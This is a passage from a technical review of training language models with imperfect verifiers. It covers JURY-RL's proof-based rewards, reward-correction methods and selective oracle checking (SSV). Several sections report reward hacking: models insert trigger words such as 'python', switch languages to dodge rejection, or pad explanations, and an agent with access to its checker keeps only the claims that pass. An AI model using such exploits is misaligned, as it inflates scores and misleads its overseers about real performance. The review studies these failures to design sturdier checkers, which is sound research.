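| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Answers from the 72B model | 35.13 | 32.00 | 41.82 |
| 72B model as judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
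| Student's own vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 34.74 | 30.48 | 41.26 |
| *JURY-RL* | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

*JURY-RL* scores within 0.4 points of training on the answer key for all three students, and 0.9 to 2.8 points above training on the vote alone. Compared with training on the 72B model's answers, it scores 0.3 points higher for Qwen3, 0.2 lower for Llama and 2.1 higher for Qwen2.5-7B. The advantage of proofs over a large model's unchecked answers therefore comes mainly from Qwen2.5-7B.

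The comparison with the judge does not isolate the effect of proofs either. The judge assessed each rollout, while the prover checked only the plurality answer, and the judge's runs had no ResZero fallback. Replacing Lean with the judge and keeping the rest of *JURY-RL* unchanged would isolate that effect.

On Qwen2.5-7B, *JURY-RL* ties with training on the answer key only because of the tests outside mathematics. It averages 46.9% on the five maths tests, against 48.4% for the answer key, with the largest gaps on the two AIME tests. It makes up the difference elsewhere, especially in general knowledge, where it scores 50.0% against 45.1%. Another comparison in the paper reverses the order in maths, with 48.1% for *JURY-RL* and 46.6% for the key. Chen and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The first pair of maths figures averages several sampled answers per problem, while the second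 reports "pass@1", or single-answer accuracy. If pass@1 used only one sample per problem, the first pair is more reliable, because a single answer can shift an AIME score by 3.3 points.

*JURY-RL* has a clearer lead when a model may answer each problem several times. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right, with k between 4 and 16 depending on the test. On this measure, *JURY-RL* averages 59.4%, 48.5% and 64.0% on the three students, compared with 55.4%, 45.5% and 62.5% for the answer key. Small tests influence these averages too. On Qwen3-1.7B, solving five more AIME problems accounts for 3.3 of the 4.1 points of its lead. The number of different answers per problem also stayed high during training with *JURY-RL*, while under the vote reward it soon fell towards one.

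The results for rephrased questions suggest that a baseline's score depends on who runs it. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama model as Chen and colleagues on 7,500 MATH problems, with the same group size, batch size and learning rate. Over the four maths tests that both papers use, the two groups got nearly the same averages with the answer key (39.7% and 39.9%) and with the vote (38.8% and 39.3%). With rephrased questions, however, Zhang and colleagues reached 40.9% and Chen and colleagues 38.6%. *JURY-RL* scored 40.7%, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' result for the original version of the rephrasing method. Version III of that method reached 41.8%, but Chen and colleagues did not compare *JURY-RL* with versions II and III.

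### Proofs at test time

Chen and colleagues also trained on the test questions themselves, as in *TTRL*. Qwen2.5-7B at first improved on AIME 2024 and AMC with the vote as reward, then fell below its starting point. It kept improving with *JURY-RL*. The larger Qwen2.5-14B averaged 49.8% over five tests with *JURY-RL* and 46.2% with the vote. The difference on each of the two AIME tests was two problems out of 30, and these four problems account for 2.7 of the 3.5 points between the averages.

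Chen and colleagues tested voting with less favourable settings than the original experiment used. They took eight votes per question, compared with 64 for Zuo and colleagues, and their learning rate was six times the original peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B trained on votes alone reached 23.3% on AIME 2024 and 56.6% on AMC, while *JURY-RL* reached 16.7% and 47.0% with a model twice that size. The groups sampled their answers differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, well-tuned voting can probably do much better on small test sets than the comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests.

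### What to reward when no proof succeeds

Chen and colleagues tested their fallback by changing only the reward for groups whose plurality answer remained unproved. The table gives averages across the nine tests, with the plain vote for comparison.

| Reward when no proof succeeds | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, without a prover | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
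| Plurality answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Randomly chosen answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Nothing | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

The plurality fallback gives exactly the same rewards as the plain vote. Whether or not the proof succeeds, every response with the plurality answer gets a reward of 1 and every other response gets 0. The first two rows of the table should therefore agree apart from chance. Yet Chen and colleagues conclude from the fallback's low scores that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse.

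The runs with the plain vote and the plurality fallback differ by 4.4 points on Qwen3, 0.4 on Llama and 7.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. On AMC, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.7% with the plain vote and 14.8% with the plurality fallback. Unless the code differs from the published description, both runs used the same reward, so these gaps show how far apart two such runs can end up.

This matters for every comparison in the paper. Chen and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals but do not state how many training runs they cover. The intervals for the two AMC scores are ±1.3 and ±1.0, far too narrow to explain a gap of 24 points. They probably reflect the choice of sampled answers and test questions, not the variation between training runs. Zuo and colleagues, Shafayat and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many runs their main results cover either, so each result may rest on a single run.

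ResZero beats zero reward by 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points on the three students. On both Qwen models, this lead is much smaller than the gap between the two runs with identical rewards. That gap is not a proper error margin for ResZero, because runs that can collapse probably vary more than stable ones. The lead on all three students is some evidence of a real effect, but the evidence is weak without repeated runs. The evidence that a random reward is worse than zero reward is stronger, since the random reward scored 2.8 to 6.2 points lower.

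Chen and colleagues also varied c, the size of the penalty on an unproved plurality answer. At c = 0, the number of different answers per problem fell sharply during training. Every positive value they tried kept that number high, but c = 0.1 slightly reduced reward and accuracy, so they chose c = 0.01. This pattern fits ResZero's algebra, in which the size of c matters only when the minority answers have unequal support. In the 4/3/1 split, for example, raising c from 0.01 to 0.1 changes the plurality answer's advantage from −0.02 to −0.24.

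### How good the oracle is

The pipeline's precision of 84.5% and recall of 88.0%, together with the share of right plurality answers, determine how many proposals it should confirm. For the Qwen2.5-7B run, the confirmed share should be

- 0.509 × 0.880 / 0.845 = 53.0% at the start,
- 0.679 × 0.880 / 0.845 = 70.7% at the end.

Chen and colleagues report exactly these two values, which they say they tracked during training. The shares could be measurements that match the formula this closely by chance, or they could have been calculated with the formula.

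The estimate that right answers rise from 13% of the fallback cases at the start to 28% at the end also assumes that precision stays constant. But as the student improves, fewer proposals are wrong, so precision should rise if the pipeline keeps accepting the same share of wrong ones. For precision to stay at 84.5%, that share must rise from 17% to 34%, which could happen if the student's remaining errors were harder to detect. If the share stayed at 17%, the pipeline would confirm only 65% of all proposals at the end, and right answers would make up 23% of the fallback cases.

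Chen and colleagues found that validation accuracy ended up at similar levels whether the prover had sixteen attempts or one, even though recall fell from nearly 90% to about 30%. Precision stayed at around 85% throughout. They conclude that precision matters more than recall for stable training.

But the result also raises doubts about how much the proofs contribute. With a single attempt, the pipeline would confirm only about 18% of proposals at the start, and ResZero would set the rewards for the other 82%. If training works nearly as well that way, either a few proofs are enough or ResZero produces much of the improvement. Running ResZero on every group, without a prover, would help distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues tested four fallbacks behind the proof check but did not test ResZero alone.

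### More candidates and the time they take

An oracle that checks only the most common answer in each group could miss correct answers that lost the vote. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the oracle checking the two or three most common answers. Accuracy on 5,000 held-out MATH problems levelled off at around 72% whether the oracle checked one, two or three answers per group.

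One reason is that there was little to recover: a right answer lost to a wrong plurality in only 7.6% of groups at the start. The oracle's errors may be another reason, because they could make the second check reward more wrong answers than right ones. Of every 1,000 groups at the start of training, 470 have no proof after the first check. If false acceptances are independent of whether a group contains a right minority answer, about 63 of these 470 groups contain one. Even if that answer always came second in the vote, the pipeline would confirm it in only about 55 groups. In the other 407 groups, any second answer is wrong, and at an error rate of 17% the pipeline would accept up to 68 of these answers.

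These figures assume that the oracle makes as many mistakes on second-choice answers as on plurality answers. If it does, extra checks would help more with a more precise oracle, or with a student whose minority answers more often include a right one.

At first, checking even one answer per group takes longer than the training itself. A step takes about 100 seconds without verification, and checking 128 new proposals adds about 200 seconds. The six passes take roughly 350 steps, or 9.7 hours without checks. Every proposal in the first pass is new, so checking adds 3.3 hours during that pass. If the students never repeated a proposal, checking would add 19.4 hours over the whole run. The pipeline reuses stored verdicts, so the actual added time is between 3.3 and 19.4 hours.

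Replacing the proof pipeline with a judge model would save little time, even though the judge's replies are much shorter. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the proof pipeline took 324 seconds with sixteen attempts, and the 72B judge took 290 seconds with four votes per problem. The prover wrote more than twelve times as many tokens per response, but it is a smaller model and generated them about sixteen times as fast.

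## Training experiments: when the oracle is wrong

Under the propose-only rule, a faulty oracle can put errors into the rewards, but a bad vote alone cannot. Chen and colleagues' Lean pipeline accepts about one in six wrong proposals. Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers suggest that the damage depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

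### Errors in real checkers

A rule-based checker compares the final answer with an answer key, and may reject 12/36 because the key has 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of one training set in which over 38% of the answers such a checker rejected were correct. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which can differ greatly from the share of correct answers that were rejected.

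Judge models often err in the other direction. Cai and colleagues also cite false-acceptance rates of 35% to 66.8% for judges, including GPT-4o, when an answer opens with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a single token can manipulate a judge. They also summarise *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which compared both kinds of checker on maths problems. The judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but models trained against them exploited their weaknesses and ended up worse. A good score on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe for training, because training changes the answers it has to check.

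### Random errors

Cai and colleagues model a checker that accepts any wrong answer with probability ρ0 and rejects any right answer with probability ρ1, whatever the question or the wording. If R* is the reward an answer deserves and R̃ the reward it gets, then on average

E[R̃ | R*] = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)R* + ρ0

The gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, which is about 0.71 for the Lean pipeline's error rates. Egashira and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), in which training can still succeed fully if the gap is positive but collapses if it is negative. Egashira and colleagues' own experiments on arithmetic problems are consistent with the prediction for a positive gap. Randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers, or randomly rejecting 50% of right ones, slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy.

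Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random verifier errors on short Python problems, using unit tests as the reference. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers with probability p. Reversing every reward in a group turns each GRPO advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, which has the same sign as A when p is below one half.

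Qwen3 8B, trained on the true test results, averaged a reward of 0.890 on validation problems late in training. With errors in those results, average reward fell by less than one point at the tested error rates up to 20%, by about two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not rule out a larger drop than the average.

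Errors that reverse single answers seem to do more harm than errors that reverse whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single-answer errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors, compared with 0.900 without errors. A single reversed answer changes the ranking within its group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then distorts the other answers' advantages too. Only two training runs support the 0.864 figure.

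Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up. *JURY-RL* stores past verdicts, so once Lean accepts a wrong answer, that answer earns the reward whenever it wins the vote again. Training's tolerance for random errors may not extend to errors that repeat.

### Correcting the reward

A team that knows both error rates can undo their average effect. The *backward correction* of Cai and colleagues replaces each reward with

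R̂ = (R̃ − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the rates in their main experiment, an accepted answer earns 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. The checker accepts 80% of right answers, so they earn (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1)/0.7 = 1 on average. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so they earn (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1)/0.7 = 0 on average. The correction also magnifies noise, because it widens the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers from 1 to 1.43. The gap would be 10 if the two error rates added up to 0.9.

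Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction because it normalises rewards within each group. A group's advantages are the same whether its rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected rewards directly in the update.

Their *forward correction* needs only the false-rejection rate, ρ1. It multiplies the update by ρ1 for an accepted answer and by ρ1 − 1 for a rejected one, which gives +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one, so training works by making wrong answers less likely.

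Both corrections change less than they seem to. The forward weight is the raw reward minus a constant, R̃ − (1 − ρ1), and the backward correction subtracts a constant and then multiplies by another. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so under this noise model the raw reward already gives the right gradient direction on average, before GRPO normalises it. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. It can still help by changing the variance of the updates and their size relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

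With artificial errors, both corrections beat uncorrected GRPO on Qwen and Llama models and came close to training on true rewards. However, the corrected runs also skipped GRPO's normalisation, and none of the experiment's five variants tested that change alone. Wrong estimates of the error rates did little harm to the forward correction, but the backward correction got worse when the estimates were too high, because its denominator became too small.

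To estimate ρ1 for real errors, Cai and colleagues have a small judge model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. They call these rechecks *appeals* and base the estimate on the share of verdicts overturned. The table gives average accuracy over six maths tests.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
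|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Judge model | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scores 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain rule-based checker. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that random seeds and decoding settings alone can shift an AIME score by 3 to 5 points, which is a reason for caution about margins of this size. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the two AIME tests account for 1.7 of the correction's 2.1-point lead.

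Tu and colleagues also found signs that some Qwen models had seen older tests. Given only the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, but none of the AIME 2025 problems. A small Llama model answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. If training helps a model recall answers it has memorised, its score can rise even when the reward is poor. Memorisation is less likely to explain the gain on Llama, but that gain is only 1.4 points, not much larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.8 to 0.9 points on each score. Cai and colleagues use 16 samples for every model, so Tu and colleagues' complaint that papers give trained models more attempts than the baselines does not apply here.

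In a harder test, the checker's error rates depended on the answer's format. It rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The seed effects above cannot easily explain a gap this large. The result also suggests that uncorrected GRPO sometimes tolerates errors less well than it did in the arithmetic and coding experiments.

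### Errors that a model can learn

Egashira and colleagues built their checkers by adding one fault at a time to an exact checker. Their models started at about 20% accuracy on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and reached about 90% with the exact checker. The next table compares the faults.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay, then nearly normal accuracy |
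| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Plateau below normal accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

False rejections mostly caused delays because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo, the other model, inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models still had to get the sum right to earn a reward.

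By about step 50, the checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer the model wrote. Nearly all the rewards in each group were then equal, so training stalled.

The two trigger words led to different results because the model behaved differently when it used them. With "Certainly", it added a polite opening and still calculated correctly. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that an exact checker would give to answers containing the trigger. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and frequent phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before they could do harm.

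The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. It still produced worse results, probably because it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using the exact checker once every ten steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but a collapsing run needed it every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything and gave no signal, so only the exact checks guided training. A team with an expensive but reliable oracle could therefore reserve it for regular short periods of training, provided the everyday checker does not reward behaviour that conflicts with the task.

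In *JURY-RL*, the proof pipeline receives only the problem and the final answer, so a phrase in the student's reasoning cannot influence it. An exploit would have to be in the final answer, and that answer would have to win the vote. For example, an answer that restated the question could produce a theorem that is true but trivial. Limiting the vote to proposing answers does not prevent this, since a model that has learned such an exploit will also vote for it.

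### Seven ways to degrade an exact checker

Arithmetic problems have exact answers but no exact way to score an explanation. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) scored explanations exactly by using authorization policies, the rules that allow or block an action in a computer system. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that guarantees a given decision.

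The model explains a decision by citing features. Its reward is the harmonic mean (F1) of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal set, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal set that the model cites. If three features form the only minimal set, citing just those three gives an F1 of 1. Citing those three plus five others gives a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so F1 drops to 0.55.

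Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this checker in seven ways:

- *Outcome only* checks the decision and ignores the reasons.
- *Sufficiency* checks whether the cited features guarantee the decision, even if the list includes irrelevant ones.
- *Recall only* drops the precision term.
- *Extraction noise* randomly changes which features count as cited.
- *Coarse taxonomy* treats related features as the same.
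- *Stale policy* uses a policy with one rule missing.
- *LLM judge* has a language model identify the cited features.

They first audited each checker on explanations written with good, partial or padded lists of features. The *selection error* is the chance that the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each checker for 150 steps. Before training, its true score on unfamiliar policies was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, each comes from a separate training run.

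| Checker used in training | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
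| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Only the sufficiency and recall-only checkers led to exploitation. The model padded its lists of cited features, which reached 7.5 and 8.6 features by the end of the two sufficiency runs, but its explanations did not get longer. In the first of these runs, the checker's score on the unfamiliar policies was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The outcome-only checker soon gave every answer the maximum score, so 137 of the 150 steps had no signal. Extraction noise weakened learning but gave the model nothing to exploit. The stale policy and the judge did no measurable harm, and the coarse taxonomy did little harm, because these checkers mostly ranked explanations correctly.

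#### How well the audit predicted the damage

Selection error alone ranks the checkers poorly. The outcome-only checker had by far the highest value but did less damage than the sufficiency checker. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply the selection error s by u, the share of training steps that have any signal, which they say a short pilot run can estimate. They fit

damage ≈ β × s × u

where damage is the true score lost compared with exact training. The slope β is 1.81 for *optimistic* checkers, which on average score explanations too high, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the outcome-only checker, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.504 × 13/150 ≈ 0.08, about half the actual loss of 0.16. Across all 13 runs with a degraded checker, it explains 92% of the variation. However, they ran the audit behind this fit after the training runs, so the close match is not a successful prediction.

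In a second implementation, which was a fairer test, the same kinds of failure appeared again. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The losses were smaller, from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The audit predicted the kind of failure but not its severity.

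The harm also depended on the model's ability. The sufficiency checker hardly harmed a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, but a better-prepared version lost 0.087. A pilot with a weak model could therefore miss an exploit that a stronger model would find.

This audit succeeded where the error rates of Egashira and colleagues failed, partly because its test explanations included padding. Checking only the model's initial answers would have revealed less about behaviour that became common later. An auditor still has to think of an exploit, or generate examples of it by search, before measuring it. Exact references are also rare in practice, and without one the auditor needs a better oracle than the one being tested.

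### Search pressure and access to the checker

An agent can also exploit a checker without any training, by choosing what to submit. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an agent that designs machine-learning systems and gives reasons for its choices. If the agent claims that a feature matters, the checker removes the feature, retrains the system and measures the loss in accuracy. The score is an average over the agent's claims, so leaving out weak claims should raise it.

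Lee and colleagues first measured the checker's influence on the search by dividing its average contribution to the objective by the standard deviation of the accuracy scores. In their original system this ratio was at most 0.089, too low to test whether the agent would exploit the checker. They raised it to as much as 63.7, but the agent still did not shorten its lists of claims. When they told it to shorten the lists, it cut them by 18 to 35% on four of six datasets. The agent could have used this exploit but did not discover it in searches of at most 38 proposals, with no feedback on how many claims it had made. This is weak evidence about what a longer search would find.

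Access to the checker before submission had a clearer effect. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50% when the agent could test features first, but on held-out data the checker's score for the agent's reasons fell from 0.034 to 0.016. The agent apparently kept the claims that passed without giving better reasons overall. The pass rate alone would have suggested an improvement. Part of the fall may come from the scoring rules, which cap the scores of small systems. Each figure is also based on only three runs. Limiting how often an agent can query the oracle, or reserving some checks for the final submission, would reduce this selection.

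### Does precision matter more than recall?

Chen and colleagues concluded that precision matters more because *JURY-RL* reached similar accuracy with one proof attempt as with sixteen, despite much lower recall. Several of the experiments above support them:

- Learnable false acceptances caused plateaus and collapses for Egashira and colleagues, while false rejections caused delays.
- Optimistic checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking that reached training, according to Arunkumar and colleagues. The ratio was 3.2 in the second implementation, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.
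- A 4-billion-parameter judge with recall above 90% but lower precision trained Qwen3 8B badly in the experiments of Plesner and colleagues. The true score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while a larger judge reached 0.871.

The last comparison used one run per judge, and the judges graded different answers because each was used to train a different model. Plesner and colleagues do not claim that precision matters more.

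An experiment that applies checker errors to whole groups cannot settle whether false acceptance or false rejection does more harm. Suppose that, for each group, the checker rejects all right answers with probability a and independently accepts all wrong ones with probability b. If only one of these errors occurs, every rollout gets the same reward and the group provides no training signal. If both occur, all advantages change sign. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, 63% of groups keep their advantages, 3% have them reversed and 34% lose them. Swapping a and b gives the same percentages, so the two kinds of error do equal harm when they affect whole groups in this way.

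Under GRPO, random false acceptances and false rejections of single answers also have equal and opposite effects. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and if all eight are right and it rejects one, that answer gets −2.65. Which error does more harm then depends on how often each occurs, which depends on how good the model already is. With equal error rates, false acceptances are more common on hard problems and false rejections on easy ones. This may be why Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues) found random false rejections more damaging on the easy problems of GSM8K.

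Pessimistic errors can also do serious damage. Extraction noise of 15% lowered the true score by 0.19 and 0.22 in two runs, nearly as much as the exploited sufficiency checker, which lowered it by 0.20 and 0.23. With ten features, 15% noise changes about 80% of explanations.

The evidence is mixed on whether rechecking rejected answers helps. The recheck with TinyV described earlier raised accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues used the same small judge to recheck answers the rule-based checker had rejected, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points on three of four models compared with the rule-based checker alone, and rose by 0.4 points on the other. A recheck can recover a right answer, but it also gives a wrong one a second chance to pass, so whether it helps depends on how often the second checker accepts wrong answers.

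The case for precision is therefore strongest when a model can learn to trigger false acceptances, and weak when errors fall randomly on individual answers. There is a further reason to favour precision in *JURY-RL* if its fallback is zero reward. A missed proof then gives the model no misleading training signal, whereas a checker that rejects single rollouts can directly penalise a right answer.

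Low recall does more harm when the missed answers come from the same kind of problem. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in a field, the model cannot learn from its rewards there. A proof pipeline could have a similar effect on hard problems, since the translator in *JURY-RL* fails on them more often. Average recall can therefore look acceptable while the oracle misses correct answers to many of the problems on which the model most needs to improve.

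## Answer-time experiments: calling the oracle selectively

After training, a false acceptance affects only that answer and any later work that relies on it. This makes it harder to justify sending every accepted answer to the oracle, and three methods let a cheap signal accept some answers without an oracle call. Selective Strong Verification (SSV) and a later extension, OMVV, call the oracle mainly when the cheap signal is inconclusive. Weaver combines many weak verifiers and never calls an oracle on individual answers.

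### How SSV works

The two-threshold theorem of Kiyani and colleagues assumes a calibrated score. SSV is their algorithm for a stream of answers whose scores may be badly calibrated. A team sets two targets: α, the share of wrong answers that SSV may accept unchecked, and β, the share of right answers that it may reject unchecked. SSV then adjusts an accept threshold τ_A and a reject threshold τ_R as verdicts arrive. For an answer with score w, it proceeds as follows:

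- If w lies between the thresholds, SSV calls the oracle and follows its verdict.
- If w is above τ_A, SSV usually accepts the answer unchecked. With a small probability q, it calls the oracle and follows the verdict instead.
- If w is below τ_R, SSV usually rejects the answer unchecked, again with a small probability of a call.

The thresholds change only after a call. If the oracle finds the answer wrong, the new accept threshold is

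τ_A + η(1[w > τ_A] − α)/q

Here 1[w > τ_A] is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, η sets the step size, and q is the probability that SSV would check such an answer (1 for answers between the thresholds). If the oracle finds the answer right, the new reject threshold is τ_R + η(β − 1[w < τ_R])/q. Another rule keeps the thresholds from crossing.

With α = 0.05, η = 0.01 and q = 0.05, τ_A rises by 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19 if a random call shows that an answer above τ_A is wrong. If the oracle refutes an answer between the thresholds, τ_A falls by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The rises and falls balance when 5% of wrong answers score above τ_A, which is the target.

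Dividing by q compensates for unseen errors, as the weighting for random nomination does. At q = 0.05, each error that SSV finds above τ_A counts as 20 errors. This is correct on average but noisy, since finding one such error can move the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99.

### Why the calls must be random

Without random calls, the oracle would check only the answers between the thresholds. Kiyani and colleagues point out that SSV could then accept nearly everything and get no feedback on its errors.

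The update rule would even make this outcome likely. Every wrong answer between the thresholds lowers τ_A, because it counts as an error that SSV avoided. Every right answer there raises τ_R for the same reason. If no errors were discovered outside this region to push the thresholds back, they would move towards each other until hardly any answers fell between them and the oracle calls stopped. The recorded number of false acceptances would stay at zero, however many wrong answers SSV had accepted.

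Random calls also let the thresholds follow a change in the questions or the model, whereas a one-time audit of a surrogate becomes outdated.

### The error guarantee

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false acceptance rate over N wrong answers is at most α + Δ, where

Δ = (1 + 2η/q_min)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(N q_min)) + ln(4/δ)/(3N q_min)

and q_min is the smallest call probability used in the run. The same bound holds for false rejections, with β in place of α and N counting right answers. The proof makes no assumptions about the questions, the model or the quality of the cheap score, but it does take the oracle's verdict as the truth.

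The table shows Δ for η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Smallest call probability | 1,000 wrong answers | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 1 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The middle term usually dominates, and it depends on N × q_min. If a team makes random calls a tenth as often, it needs about ten times as many wrong answers for the same guarantee. With a target of 5% and a call probability of 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that false acceptances are at most 20% after 10,000 wrong answers, so the guarantee is weak for short runs.

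The target limits the share of *wrong* answers that SSV accepts, so precision still depends on the share of all answers that are right. If both error rates are exactly 15%, about 1.5% of accepted answers are wrong on the level-2 MATH problems, where 92.2% of answers are right, and about 16% are wrong on level 5, where 47.9% are right.

### Tests on Sudoku and mathematics

In the Sudoku test, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4×4 puzzles one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat scored each proposed digit, and a program that knew the solution served as the oracle. The percentages after "SSV" are the targets for both kinds of error.

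| Policy | Puzzles solved | Oracle calls per puzzle | Score calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle checks everything | 44.2% | 5.32 | – |
| SSV, 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 5.19 |
| SSV, 3% | 42.7% | 2.14 | 5.20 |
| SSV, 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 5.22 |
| SSV, 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 5.18 |
| SSV, 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 | 4.84 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 | 6.00 |

At the 1% setting, SSV made 46% fewer oracle calls than the full check and kept 90% of the full check's advantage over the cheap score. Tightening the targets to 0.1% raised the number of calls to 3.31 without solving more puzzles. The full check solved fewer than half of the puzzles, because the oracle cannot supply the right digit when it rejects a wrong one.

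At the 1% setting, SSV makes 5.19 score calls to avoid 2.45 oracle calls, so it saves money only if a score call costs less than 47% of an oracle call. In this experiment, the score cost more than the oracle, because the score came from a language model and the oracle was a simple program. On MATH, the oracle was instead GPT-4o, which compared each answer with the answer key. The results therefore measure how many oracle calls SSV can avoid, and the saving in money or time would depend on the oracle used in practice.

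On the level-5 MATH problems, SSV solved 60% with 2 oracle calls per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 calls for the full check. It avoided 29% of the calls but lost 3.5 percentage points, a worse trade-off than on Sudoku, because the scores of right and wrong solutions overlap more. A randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time at level 2 but only 74% at level 5.

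Because of this overlap, the thresholds must be set further apart. For a 5% target, τ_A must lie above the scores of 95% of wrong solutions. Suppose the scores of right and wrong solutions follow normal curves of equal width that match the 88% and 74%. Then 51% of right solutions would score above τ_A at level 2, but only 23% at level 5. With the same target for false rejections, the oracle would need to check 44% of all solutions at level 2 and 72% at level 5, not counting random calls.

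In the runs for which Kiyani and colleagues list final error rates, both rates ended within one percentage point of their targets. However, the step sizes and starting thresholds varied with the problem level and target. A team applying SSV to a new stream would have to choose these values before seeing the results.

### OMVV: choosing among cheap verifiers

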